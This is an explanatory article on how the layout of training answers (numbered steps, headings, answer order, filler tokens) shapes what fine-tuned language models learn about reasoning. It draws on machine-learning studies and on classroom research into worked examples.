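# Why the presentation format of training answers changes what a language model learns about reasoning

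## What the format of a training answer is, and how a model learns from it

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on very large amounts of general text, and many then train it further on questions with written-out answers, such as mathematics problems, so that it does better on new questions of the same kind. Each answer has content, which is its facts and inferences, and a presentation format, which includes its steps, headings, length, and the placement and order of its parts. Two sets of training answers can agree on every fact and final result but have quite different formats. Models trained on the two sets can then differ noticeably in how many new problems they solve, and researchers disagree about why.

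Suppose a customer buys 3 pens at 4 dollars each and 2 books at 15 dollars each, and pays with 50 dollars. How much change should the customer get? The answer is 8 dollars, and a developer could write it in a training set in any of the following ways.

| Layout | Text of the training answer |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | 8 |
| One line of equations | 50 − (3 × 4 + 2 × 15) = 50 − 42 = 8 |
| Numbered steps | 1. The pens cost 3 × 4 = 12. 2. The books cost 2 × 15 = 30. 3. Together they cost 12 + 30 = 42. 4. The change is 50 − 42 = 8. |
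| Template with headings | Analysis: We need the total cost, and then the change from 50. Solution: 1. Pens: 3 × 4 = 12. 2. Books: 2 × 15 = 30. 3. Total: 12 + 30 = 42. 4. Change: 50 − 42 = 8. Conclusion: The change is 8 dollars. |
| Calculations apart from the prose | Find what the pens cost and what the books cost, add the two amounts, and take the sum from the money paid. Calculations: 3 × 4 = 12; 2 × 15 = 30; 12 + 30 = 42; 50 − 42 = 8. |
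| Answer first | The change is 8 dollars. The pens cost 3 × 4 = 12 and the books 2 × 15 = 30, which makes 42, and 50 − 42 = 8. |

The headed template is a cut-down version of one in *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), which used ChatGPT to rewrite existing training answers. The layout with separate calculations follows a variant from the same study.

These formats differ in how finely they divide the steps, their labels and headings, their length, and the placement and order of their parts. The line of equations omits 12 and 30, while the numbered steps show every intermediate result. The template would lose almost no information without its "Analysis", "Solution" and "Conclusion" labels. The layout with separate calculations contains the same four equations as the numbered steps but separates each equation from the phrase that explains it. The answer-first layout puts the result before its reasons.

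Hardly any two rows of the table differ in only one of these. Going from the numbered steps to the template adds headings, an opening plan, extra words and a second statement of the result. If a model does better after training on the template, any of those could be responsible. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, found the same problem in research on shortening written reasoning. Some methods delete whole steps and others delete single tokens, but the methods also differ in how they decide what to keep, so a difference in results could come from either. Studies that rewrite the reasoning rarely separate the effect of reorganising it from the effect of shortening it. Lyu and colleagues therefore compared four degrees of reorganisation, from trimming spare words to regenerating the solution in a fixed template, at comparable amounts of shortening.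 The strict version of this precaution is a format control, a comparison in which only the format differs and the questions, content, length and number of examples are held equal. This is hard to do fully, since finer steps nearly always take more words.

Solutions with the same final answer can still differ in content. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, rewrote a strong model's solutions so that smaller models could follow them more easily. They left each final answer unchanged, but their rewriting also aims to remove attempts that the strong model had tried and abandoned, which are part of the content. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected solutions from two strong models to the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems and kept only those with correct final answers.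 One model kept branching off into alternative ideas, while the other deduced more directly. Their solutions therefore contain different inferences, so the study bears on layout only indirectly.

### How fine-tuning works

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks and line breaks. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example questions and answers, in which the model learns to predict each token of the answer from the tokens before it. The base model is the model before this fine-tuning.

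People can write the training answers, but very often another model does. In this practice, called distillation, a student model trains on answers that a teacher model wrote. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) traces it from Hinton and colleagues in 2015, who trained small models on a stronger model's outputs, through Kim and Rush in 2016, who used whole sequences generated by the teacher, to the present habit of training small models on the long written reasoning, or chain of thought, of models such as DeepSeek-R1. A student could in principle learn from the teacher's full set of token probabilities at every position, but it mostly gets only the text. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) explains that proprietary models often do not reveal their probabilities and that different model families cut text into tokens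 differently. The student therefore trains on the teacher's layout as well as its reasoning, whether or not anyone chose that layout.

Training needs a number to make smaller, the loss. For a question x and a training answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the training answer. A token that the model predicts with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum runs over the answer only. The question serves as context, and this is the default for question-and-answer data in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, part of a standard software library for fine-tuning.

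Under this formula, training treats layout tokens like any others. The word "Conclusion", the colon after it and the 42 each contribute a term to the sum, and nothing marks the 42 as the one that matters. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) works this out for a single prediction. The model gives each candidate token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's raw score is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct token and the predicted probability itself for every other token, with no term for the token's role in the argument.

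Some tokens take longer to learn than others, even though all carry equal weight. If "Conclusion:" stands in the same place in thousands of training answers, its probability soon approaches 1 and the slope shrinks to nearly zero. The 42 takes longer because it changes from problem to problem and the model has to work it out from the prices. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the share of tokens with a loss below 0.1 rose from about 55% to about 75%. The tokens that stayed hard to predict included words such as "Perhaps" and "Another", which open a new turn in the reasoning.

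*Skip-Thinking* (2025) argues that the student quickly learns the teacher's phrasing instead of its logic, because reasoning tokens are a small part of a written solution and stock phrases recur across all solutions. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) proposes comparing the total loss on the two kinds of token during training and giving more weight to whichever has the higher loss, usually the reasoning. The student does seem to learn the phrasing first, but it is less clear how much harm this does. Once the model predicts stock phrases almost perfectly, they hardly affect its parameters, and the remaining training signal comes from the harder tokens.

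The second consequence concerns order: each part of an answer can depend only on what stands before it. In the numbered steps, the 42 comes right after "12 + 30 =". In the line of equations the model has to produce the same 42 without having written either product. And in the answer-first layout, the 8 comes after the question and the words "The change is", so the reasons that follow cannot help to produce it, either in training or when the model later answers a new question. For a human reader, the answer-first layout has a full explanation and the bare answer has none. For the prediction of that 8 they set the model almost the same task. (Almost, because learning to predict the explanation also changes the parameters, and the same parameters produce the 8.)

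This rule also applies to headings. Once the model has written "Solution:", every later token depends on it. A heading, like other layout tokens, can therefore affect the reasoning that follows even though it contains no reasoning itself.

### Working memory, and why a transformer has no obvious equivalent

Educational psychologists have studied the layout of solutions for human learners since the 1980s, and most of that work is based on cognitive load theory. The theory starts from the small capacity of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* gives the two usual estimates of that capacity, George Miller's of about seven units and Nelson Cowan's of about four. The limit applies to unfamiliar material; a pattern the learner already knows well counts as a single unit. Kirschner, Sweller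 and colleagues (2018), in *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*, define cognitive load as the total working memory that a learning task takes up, and divide it into intrinsic and extraneous load. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and depends on how many elements the learner must consider together. Even a long list of French words has a low intrinsic load, since a student can learn *chat* without thinking of *chien*, whereas a French sentence has a high one because its words have to agree with one another. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. Learning suffers when the sum of the two loads exceeds what working memory can hold.

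In the shopping problem, relating prices, quantities and payment to one another is intrinsic load. Looking back and forth between a sentence and its calculation is extraneous load, which a teacher can remove by moving the calculation next to the sentence. Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues (2021), in *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials*, explain that when text and pictures are separated, the learner has to keep one in mind while searching for the matching part of the other, and that this effort adds nothing to learning.

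Unlike people, language models have no obvious small memory store that a clumsy layout could fill up. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which the computation at each position can draw directly on any earlier token in the text. A number from the first line of a solution does not fade by the tenth line for lack of rehearsal. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave memory tests from psychology to people and to nine language models. Every model repeated lists of up to twenty digits without a mistake, while the people managed 6.88 digits on average.

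Some researchers do apply cognitive load theory to language models. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) likens a model's limited attention to human working memory, and cites evidence that performance falls as a task requires the model to keep track of more things at once. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) also applies the theory, but notes that load in models is still hard to measure. Models do have limits of this sort, and they sometimes fail to find information in a very long text. But almost any system would be expected to perform worse on harder tasks, with or without a working memory. These comparisons also concern a model that is answering a question, whereas cognitive load theory is about learning, which in fine-tuning happens through changes to the model's parameters that reduce the loss. So when a layout helps students, it is worth checking whether it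 helps models too, but if it does, the classroom result is only weak evidence that the cause is the same.

### The tests, and the puzzle

The loss measures how well a model predicts its training answers, not how well it solves problems. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, students reached a lower loss on the solutions that produced weaker students. Researchers therefore test the fine-tuned model on problems outside the training set. A program finds the model's final answer with an answer-extraction rule, such as taking the last number in the text, and marks it.

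Three tests come up again and again:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, is a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, much like the one about the pens and books.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty.
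- AIME is an American competition paper for strong high-school students; its organiser, the MAA, sets 15 questions in three hours, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.

The easier tests no longer distinguish well between recent models. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 95% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, whichever teacher it learned from. AIME still separates small models, but on a 15-question paper one lucky answer adds almost seven percentage points. Li and colleagues averaged their AIME scores over 32 runs.

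Much of the research on format, however, used older and weaker models, for which GSM8K was still hard. For example, the GSM8K accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, rose from 46.77% to 56.63% when *Reformatted Alignment* trained it on the same questions with the answers rewritten into a headed, step-by-step layout. Given the loss, a model trained this way would be expected to write in the new layout, but this model also got the final number right more often, which is all the test program checks.

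## Learning to reason, bringing out an existing skill, and copying a layout

That gain of almost ten points on GSM8K has more than one possible cause. The rewritten answers may have taught the model something about solving word problems. Or the model may already have been able to solve them, and the new layout got it to do so. Or it may have reasoned no better than before, but written its answers in a layout that let the test program find the right number more often.

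The three explanations are reasoning transfer, elicitation and surface imitation. In reasoning transfer, the model gets better at solving problems, even when the problems and layouts are unlike the training examples. In elicitation, training makes the model use an ability it already had. In surface imitation, the model reproduces the look of reasoned answers without getting better at solving problems.

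Taken literally, the definitions overlap. Elicitation concerns where a gain came from, and reasoning transfer concerns how far it reaches, so an ability that training brought out can still carry over to new problems. To show that a model learned to reason, one has to show both that the gain carries over and that the base model lacked the ability. Surface imitation never makes a model solve more problems, but it can raise a score if raters like the layout or the extraction rule finds more answers. If the test problems closely resemble the training problems, a model can also get some right by reciting a familiar solution with new numbers.

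It is hard to tell whether training elicited an ability the model already had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model that lacks it can score the same before training, and that accuracy can rise afterwards in both cases. One remedy is to look for the ability by other means, such as prompting. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports strong performance from base models with examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

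Prompting does not always bring out a skill that a model already has. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), putting two worked solutions in the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 28.1%. Fine-tuning the same model on ten worked solutions raised its accuracy to 84.2%. Ten solutions can hardly have taught the model grade-school arithmetic, so it probably had the skill already and the prompt failed to bring it out.

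### Three pupils

A pupil who has noticed that good answers have headings might respond to the shopping problem by writing "Analysis", "Solution" and "Conclusion", then adding 4 and 15 and concluding that the change is 31 dollars. This is surface imitation, but it might still impress a teacher who skims the page.

Another pupil could always solve such problems but never showed her work. If the teacher gives marks for working, her marks jump when she starts writing it down, though she has learned no arithmetic and her final answers are no better than before. She can work in her head for as long as she likes, but a language model may well fail when it writes only the answer and succeed when it writes the steps. Training on written-out steps can then raise the number of correct answers by elicitation alone, which is a real improvement for anyone who uses the model.

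A pupil can improve by copying his teacher's habit of writing each product on its own line, even if he doesn't know why she does it. With 12 and 30 on the page, he stops losing track and solves more problems. His copying isn't surface imitation by the definition above, so evidence that a learner copies a form doesn't rule out other changes. If he would have done just as well a month earlier when told to write down each product, the layout elicited a skill he already had. If he wouldn't have, and he now tackles unfamiliar problems the same way, he has learned a method.

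Models can behave rather like this pupil. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, using reasoning tasks for which they had human solving times. The teacher wrote more on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.34 for the students, lower than the 0.53 for the comparison models, which had not trained on R1's reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the teacher's length without learning to match length to difficulty. But "mimicry" describes only part of what happened, because the students were also more accurate than the comparison models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7% overall and 96.4% against 83.9% on syllogisms. The comparison models had fine-tuning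 of their own, so these differences don't cleanly measure what distillation added.

### Six tests and what they can separate

Researchers can investigate a gain by using a format control, by training on corrupted answers that keep the layout but contain wrong numbers or reasoning, or by drawing many answers per problem from the base model to see whether any is right. They can also test the trained model on new types of problem, on familiar problems with altered numbers or wording, or with an instruction to answer in a different layout. The predictions below are about accuracy and follow from the definitions, with reasoning transfer taken to mean a newly learned skill.

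| Test | Reasoning transfer | Elicitation | Surface imitation | What the test cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format control | Layouts with the same inferences all produce gains, though some may teach better | The gain depends on whether the layout makes the model use its skill | Answers look different, but no more of them are right | Transfer and elicitation |
| Corrupted content | The gain shrinks or disappears | Much of the gain remains | The look remains, with no more problems solved | Transfer and elicitation, if the gain disappears |
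| Many samples from the base model | The trained model solves problems that the base model never solves | The base model already solves them in some samples | The trained model solves nothing new | Elicitation and imitation |
| New problem types | The gain carries over, perhaps weakly | The gain carries over wherever the base model had the skill | The layout carries over and the gain does not | Transfer and elicitation |
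| Altered numbers or wording | The gain survives | The gain survives if the existing skill is robust | Any score that came from reciting familiar solutions falls | Transfer and elicitation |
| Changed layout at test time | The gain survives if the layout leaves room for the steps | The gain may vanish if the layout suppresses the skill | Any gain in score vanishes | Elicitation and imitation, if the gain vanishes |

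Corrupted answers can wipe out an elicited gain as well as a learned one, because errors in the training answers may spoil a skill the model already had. A gain that survives tells us more, because a model is unlikely to learn correct reasoning from incorrect examples. Results from a changed layout are also hard to interpret. If the new layout puts the answer first, even a model with a sound method may fail, as would the pupil with his separate lines if someone took away his paper. A fairer test changes the headings and numbering but leaves room for working before the answer.

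Most of the tests are better at detecting surface imitation than at distinguishing a new skill from an existing one. Comparison with the base model matters most for that distinction, but it can't show on its own that fine-tuning did anything useful. A convincing case for a new skill therefore needs at least two tests. One is whether the fine-tuned model scores higher on new problems, which would rule out mere copying, and the other is whether the base model could already solve them.

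### Near and far transfer

Educational psychologists have long had to decide how different a new problem must be from those students have practised before solving it counts as understanding. Near transfer means applying what was learned to a closely similar situation, such as an exam that mixes kinds of problem students practised separately. Far transfer means applying it to a situation that seems to have little in common with the original, such as using a principle of chess strategy in politics.

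However, *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000), a review of research on worked examples, reports that a problem's surface features often mislead novices, while experts tend to look at its structure. Suppose a full 50-litre tank fills 3 cans of 4 litres and 2 drums of 15 litres. How much is left? The arithmetic is the same as in the shopping problem, but a pupil who relies on words like "buys" and "change" may not know how to solve it. And if the shopping problem asks how much more money the customer needs for a third book, the wording hardly changes, but the solution needs an extra step.

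*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) attributes a century of inconclusive debate about far transfer to researchers' failure to specify what had changed between learning and test. It sets out nine dimensions for doing so, including the field of knowledge, the time elapsed and the physical setting, and rejects the idea of a single effect size. Physical setting doesn't apply to a language model, but the claim that a gain "transfers" is still vague unless it specifies whether the topic, wording, length or layout changed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) varied task, length and format in an artificial environment, and found that written reasoning broke down outside the training distribution. It trained its models from scratch, so they had no earlier ability to elicit.

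The classroom comparison is weaker for ordinary language models. A teacher knows roughly what her pupils have seen before, but a model's pretraining text is so large that a problem far from the fine-tuning examples may be close to something the model has already seen. Success on problems unlike the training examples is decent evidence that a pupil learned something in the lesson, but for a model it may also mean that fine-tuning brought out a skill the model already had.

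### The dispute since 2023

The argument took much of its present form in May 2023, when Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. This is a claim about elicitation, or bringing out abilities the model already has, despite the word "superficial". They expected a small training set to be enough, so they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples with varied questions and answers in a uniform style. Human judges rated its answers to 300 prompts equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. With a smaller model, training on up to sixteen times as much data did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness.

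These results bear only loosely on reasoning because they measure which answers people and models preferred. The online essay *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects that the results include no benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues also report that a consistent answer format generally improved performance in preliminary experiments. They guess that it helped the model form a chain of thought, which would make the format more than a matter of style.

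In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, first published in May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested imitation models on questions with definite answers. They made these models by fine-tuning base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data, largely conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on GSM8K, and on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style, including when to use lists. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list only 83% of the time when asked again.

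This is a fairly pure case of surface imitation, with two reservations. First, the conversations hardly covered the tasks in the tests. Training on these broad conversations lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one test of factual questions from 20% to 15%. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained it on about 6,000 examples resembling that test, its accuracy rose to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. Second, the GSM8K prompt included six worked solutions, so the base model's score already included much of what a model could gain from being nudged to write steps. The result is therefore better evidence about new skills than about elicitation.

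Later studies tested LIMA's idea on reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. A handful was enough to teach the style, but performance in mathematics kept improving with more, and the study calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *LIMO* (2025) reported that a model trained on a few hundred examples reasoned well in mathematics, scoring 40.5 percentage points higher than models trained on a hundred times as much data. It attributes this to the extensive mathematical knowledge in newer base models and the detailed reasoning in its training answers. The two findings are compatible if the number of examples needed depends on what the base model already knows.

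Donoway and colleagues give a reason to expect this. If a model has several ways of responding and only needs to find out which one is wanted, a single example may settle it. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it could reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one training answer shows which. A skill made of many separate parts takes longer, because the examples have to cover them all. With 50 equally common parts, one per example, it takes about 225 random examples on average to see each part at least once. To measure how much a model absorbs from n examples, they define the excess description length

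$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

where the first term is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and the second is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Stock phrases can distort the measure with an early burst of apparent learning, so they recommend scoring only the answer tokens. Their examples of how the measure behaves are simplified models, which illustrate the difference between eliciting and teaching but don't settle which of them happened in a given fine-tuning run.

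*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) treats whether a model already had a skill as a matter of degree. Its measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance when it can call the pretrained model. Programs of a few kilobytes, about a page of plain text, were enough for strong performance in mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. Since so little information had to be added, the result supports the view that training brings out existing skills, though a short program can still make a large practical difference.

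The terms still cause confusion. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the gain from their ten examples to "format imitation", partly because examples with wrong answers worked almost as well. But by "format" they mean a step-by-step solution, and the model got far more problems right, so "elicitation" describes their result better than "surface imitation". In their October 2026 survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues still find disagreement, with some studies indicating that fine-tuning mainly reshapes behaviour and others that it extends the set of problems a model can solve. They warn that many conclusions rest on correlations. Longer training answers, for example, may also come from harder problems or a different teacher.

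## Writing out the steps

Researchers have studied written steps for longer than any other property of layout, because teachers had to decide how much of a solution to show long before language models existed. In the mid-twentieth century, many educators favoured practice. Atkinson and colleagues quote a mathematics educator who held in 1959 that the best way to teach problem solving was to give children lots of problems. The alternative is a worked example, which is a problem presented with its full step-by-step solution.

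### Students who study solutions

Sweller and Cooper compared the two approaches in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). Some ninth-grade students studied worked examples and also solved problems, while others only solved conventional problems. *Cognitive Load Theory and Mathematics Learning* (Aditomo, 2009) describes a typical task, which was to rearrange a = ag + b so that a stands alone. A worked example would show every step: subtract ag from both sides to get a − ag = b, factor out a to get a(1 − g) = b, and divide by 1 − g to get a = b/(1 − g).

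Students spent much less time studying a worked example than solving a conventional problem, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, which controlled for study time, they took about half as long and made a fifth as many errors, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper. But the advantage disappeared when the problems' structure changed even modestly. Sweller and Cooper concluded that novices know algebra as a limited number of schemas, which are remembered patterns that link a kind of problem to its solution, and that they need much more practice before general rules emerge.

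Later experiments gave mixed results on this point. In Aditomo's review, worked examples helped statistics students with both similar and modified problems, but did not help third- and fourth-graders with arithmetic. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 181 results from 55 studies, from elementary school to university. On average, students with worked examples scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than those in the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with examples would do better than about 68% of that group.

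The usual explanation is that solving an unfamiliar problem leaves little working memory for learning from it. Aditomo describes an earlier experiment from Sweller's group, in which students had to turn one number into another using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. To get from 31 to 3, they could go through 93, 24 and 72. Alternating the two operations solved every puzzle, and most students found solutions easily, but very few noticed the pattern. They had been attending to the gap between their current number and the target. A worked example removes the need to search for a solution, so the learner can attend to how the solution is built.

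There is some direct support for this. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, a review of research on instruction, report an experiment in which students learned to use a database program either by exploring it or from worked examples. The explorers rated their mental effort higher, but the difference was reliable only among the less experienced. (In what psychologists call expertise reversal, guidance that helps novices can even hinder more advanced learners.)

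The main objection concerns the comparison group. The University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, describes the alternative in the meta-analysis as more standard practice, such as solving practice problems. If students in that group get no hints and never learn where they went wrong, almost any help might work better. A fairer comparison is a computer tutor, which *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* describes as picking suitable problems, giving hints and feedback, and tracking what the student has learned.

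In *The worked-example effect* (2009), Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues made that comparison by adding worked examples, with steps that gradually disappeared, to one version of a tutor. In their first experiment, students with the examples reached a comparable level of procedural skill in less time, so the examples still had an advantage in this stronger comparison, but it was a saving of time. Lee and Anderson also describe a study by Zhu and Simon in which students learned to factor quadratic expressions about equally well by solving problems and by studying examples. The problem solvers had the necessary background, a carefully arranged sequence of problems and a way to check their answers.

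Students also differ in what they do with an example. In 1989 Chi and colleagues asked students to think aloud while they studied worked examples, then divided them by their scores on later problems. The good problem solvers explained the steps to themselves more often and more often noticed what they didn't understand. Lee and Anderson point out that they also spent longer on the examples, so the extra time could explain their success. Renkl controlled for time in 1997 and still found that the way students explained examples correlated with their scores. One successful group looked for the principle behind each step. Another tried to predict the next step, then turned the page to check.

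These differences don't show that a teacher can improve learning by asking for explanations. In one classroom study that Lee and Anderson describe, students who had to name the geometric principle behind each step did better on new problems. But Barbieri and colleagues found smaller effects when worked examples came with prompts to self-explain, and Aditomo lists three experiments in which such prompts made no difference or did harm. Students who explain well unprompted may already know more, or the prompts may add work.

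The page-turning students can be compared with a language model during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes the model predict every token of a solution and corrects it each time, but doesn't require it to work out why a step is valid. In the classroom studies, both groups work with steps, either by reading a solution or by trying to produce one, whereas a model fine-tuned on final answers alone does neither. The nearest thing to classroom practice is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards it for correct answers.

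### More computation and easier learning

Written steps can help a model in two separate ways. The first is that they give it more computation before it has to answer. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If the next token has to be the answer, all the computation that depends on the whole question has to fit into those layers. In the shopping problem, that includes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. If the model writes "12" first, that result becomes part of the text, and the model can use all its layers again for the next calculation.

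Written steps can also make the task easier to learn. Each step may depend on only a few earlier tokens, so a simple rule can predict it, even when the final answer depends on everything in the question. This helps during training, whereas the extra computation from writing out steps helps when the model answers.

Parity shows the difference. Given a string of zeros and ones, the task is to say whether the number of ones is odd (answer 1) or even (answer 0). For the string 1,0,1,1,0,0,1,0 a step-by-step solution keeps a running result:

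| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit in the question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each running result depends on the previous result and the current bit. The result flips if the bit is 1 and stays the same if it is 0. The model therefore has only four cases to learn, and a single training answer gives it eight predictions to practise on. It still has to find the right bit in the question at each step, but the rule is always the same.

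Now suppose the training answer is only the final 0. Changing any one of the eight bits would change it to 1, so if the bits are random, knowing seven of them doesn't help predict the answer. A model that has learned to combine six bits correctly therefore still has a loss of about 0.69 per answer, the same as guessing at 50/50, and its loss stays there until it takes all eight into account. A model could memorise the answers for all 256 eight-bit strings, but there are about a trillion forty-bit strings, too many to memorise.

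Parity doesn't require long computation, since a model could count all the ones at once and then check whether the total is even. The difficulty is mostly in learning that solution from training on answers. Kim and Suzuki proved a version of this in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2025), for a harder problem in which only some of the bits matter and the model has to discover which. Learning takes a very large number of updates without training on the intermediate results. A one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if it is trained on those results and given the correct earlier ones at each step.

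### Replacing the steps with dots

Researchers have replaced the steps with meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, to test how much of the benefit comes from computation alone. The filler gives the model extra positions at which to compute before it answers, but no written intermediate results, so the model can't read "12" back in and use all its layers on the next step. Work done at the dots still has to fit within the same number of layers, though the model can do calculations that don't depend on one another in parallel at different dots.

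For their 2024 paper *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With dots before the answer, the models solved inputs that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately. Checking one set of three doesn't require the result for another, so a model can spread the checks across the dots. But the models learned to use the dots only when their training data also contained written solutions that divided the work into independent checks. Solutions in which each step depended on the previous ones did not teach them to do this.

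Filler has helped much less on ordinary reasoning problems. In *Think Before You Speak* (2023), Goyal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with pause tokens in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Its score rose by 18 points on a reading comprehension test but by only about one point on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots and saw no gain in accuracy over answering directly. In December 2025, however, Ryan Greenblatt found that recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, gained several percentage points on competition mathematics without written reasoning when the prompt included filler.

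Extra computation alone seems to account for a fairly small part of the benefit on word problems, and the written results seem to matter more. These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show what percentage of the benefit comes from each. In the parity example, replacing the first seven running results with seven dots would still give the model extra room to compute, but it would remove seven of the eight useful training targets and the results the model could have continued from.

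### How many steps a model needs to see

In parity, one wrong running result makes all the later ones wrong until a second mistake cancels it. A model that has learned to predict individual steps well may therefore still fail over a long solution. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a problem simple enough that one can calculate when this happens.

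Their model has to recover D unknown weights of a linear relation from L noisy examples. The teacher's solution starts with an estimate of zero and improves it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the estimate in the direction that reduces its error on the examples. If s_k is the estimate after k steps, the next one is

$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \frac{\eta}{L}\,X\,(X^{\top}s_k - y)$$

where X contains the inputs of the examples, y contains their outputs, and η sets the size of the step. Each training solution has K steps. The model learns to predict the next estimate from the examples and the current estimate, without seeing any older ones. This is an extreme case of a step that depends on little earlier text. At test time the model feeds its own estimates back in, and it may continue for more than K steps.

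The model itself is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism by which transformers draw on earlier text. Takanami and Pehlevan fix most of its parameters and leave one matrix of D × D numbers to learn, which determines how the model uses its current estimate. They then let D, L and the number of training problems M grow in proportion, and let the penalty on large parameters shrink to zero. Their main result is that the model learns the gradient-descent rule exactly, and can follow it beyond the length of the training solutions, if

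$$\frac{M(K-1)}{D} > \max\!\left(1,\ \frac{D}{L}\right)$$

Counting the unknowns explains most of this. The matrix has D² entries. When each problem has plenty of examples, each useful training step gives D equations about the matrix. The first step of each solution isn't useful because it starts from zero, so the model can't learn from it how to use a current estimate. That leaves M(K − 1) useful steps, so the model needs M(K − 1)D to exceed D². If a problem has fewer examples than unknown weights, each step gives only L equations, and the model needs to see more steps.

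With 100 unknown weights, 200 examples per problem and 50 training problems, the left-hand side exceeds 1 once each solution has at least four steps. With only 20 training problems, solutions need at least seven steps, and with 50 problems but only 50 examples in each, they need at least six. (The result is exact only in the limit of large numbers, so these figures are illustrative.) Longer solutions can therefore make up for fewer problems, as long as the added steps give the model information that earlier steps did not.

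Below the threshold, errors can grow linearly or exponentially. With enough examples per problem but too few training steps, the model learns the rule in only some directions. In a direction it hasn't learned, it adds the same amount at every written step and never corrects the sum, so after t steps the error is proportional to t and the squared error to t². With few examples per problem, the model can learn a wrong rule that multiplies its error by some factor r at each step. If |r| > 1, the error grows exponentially.

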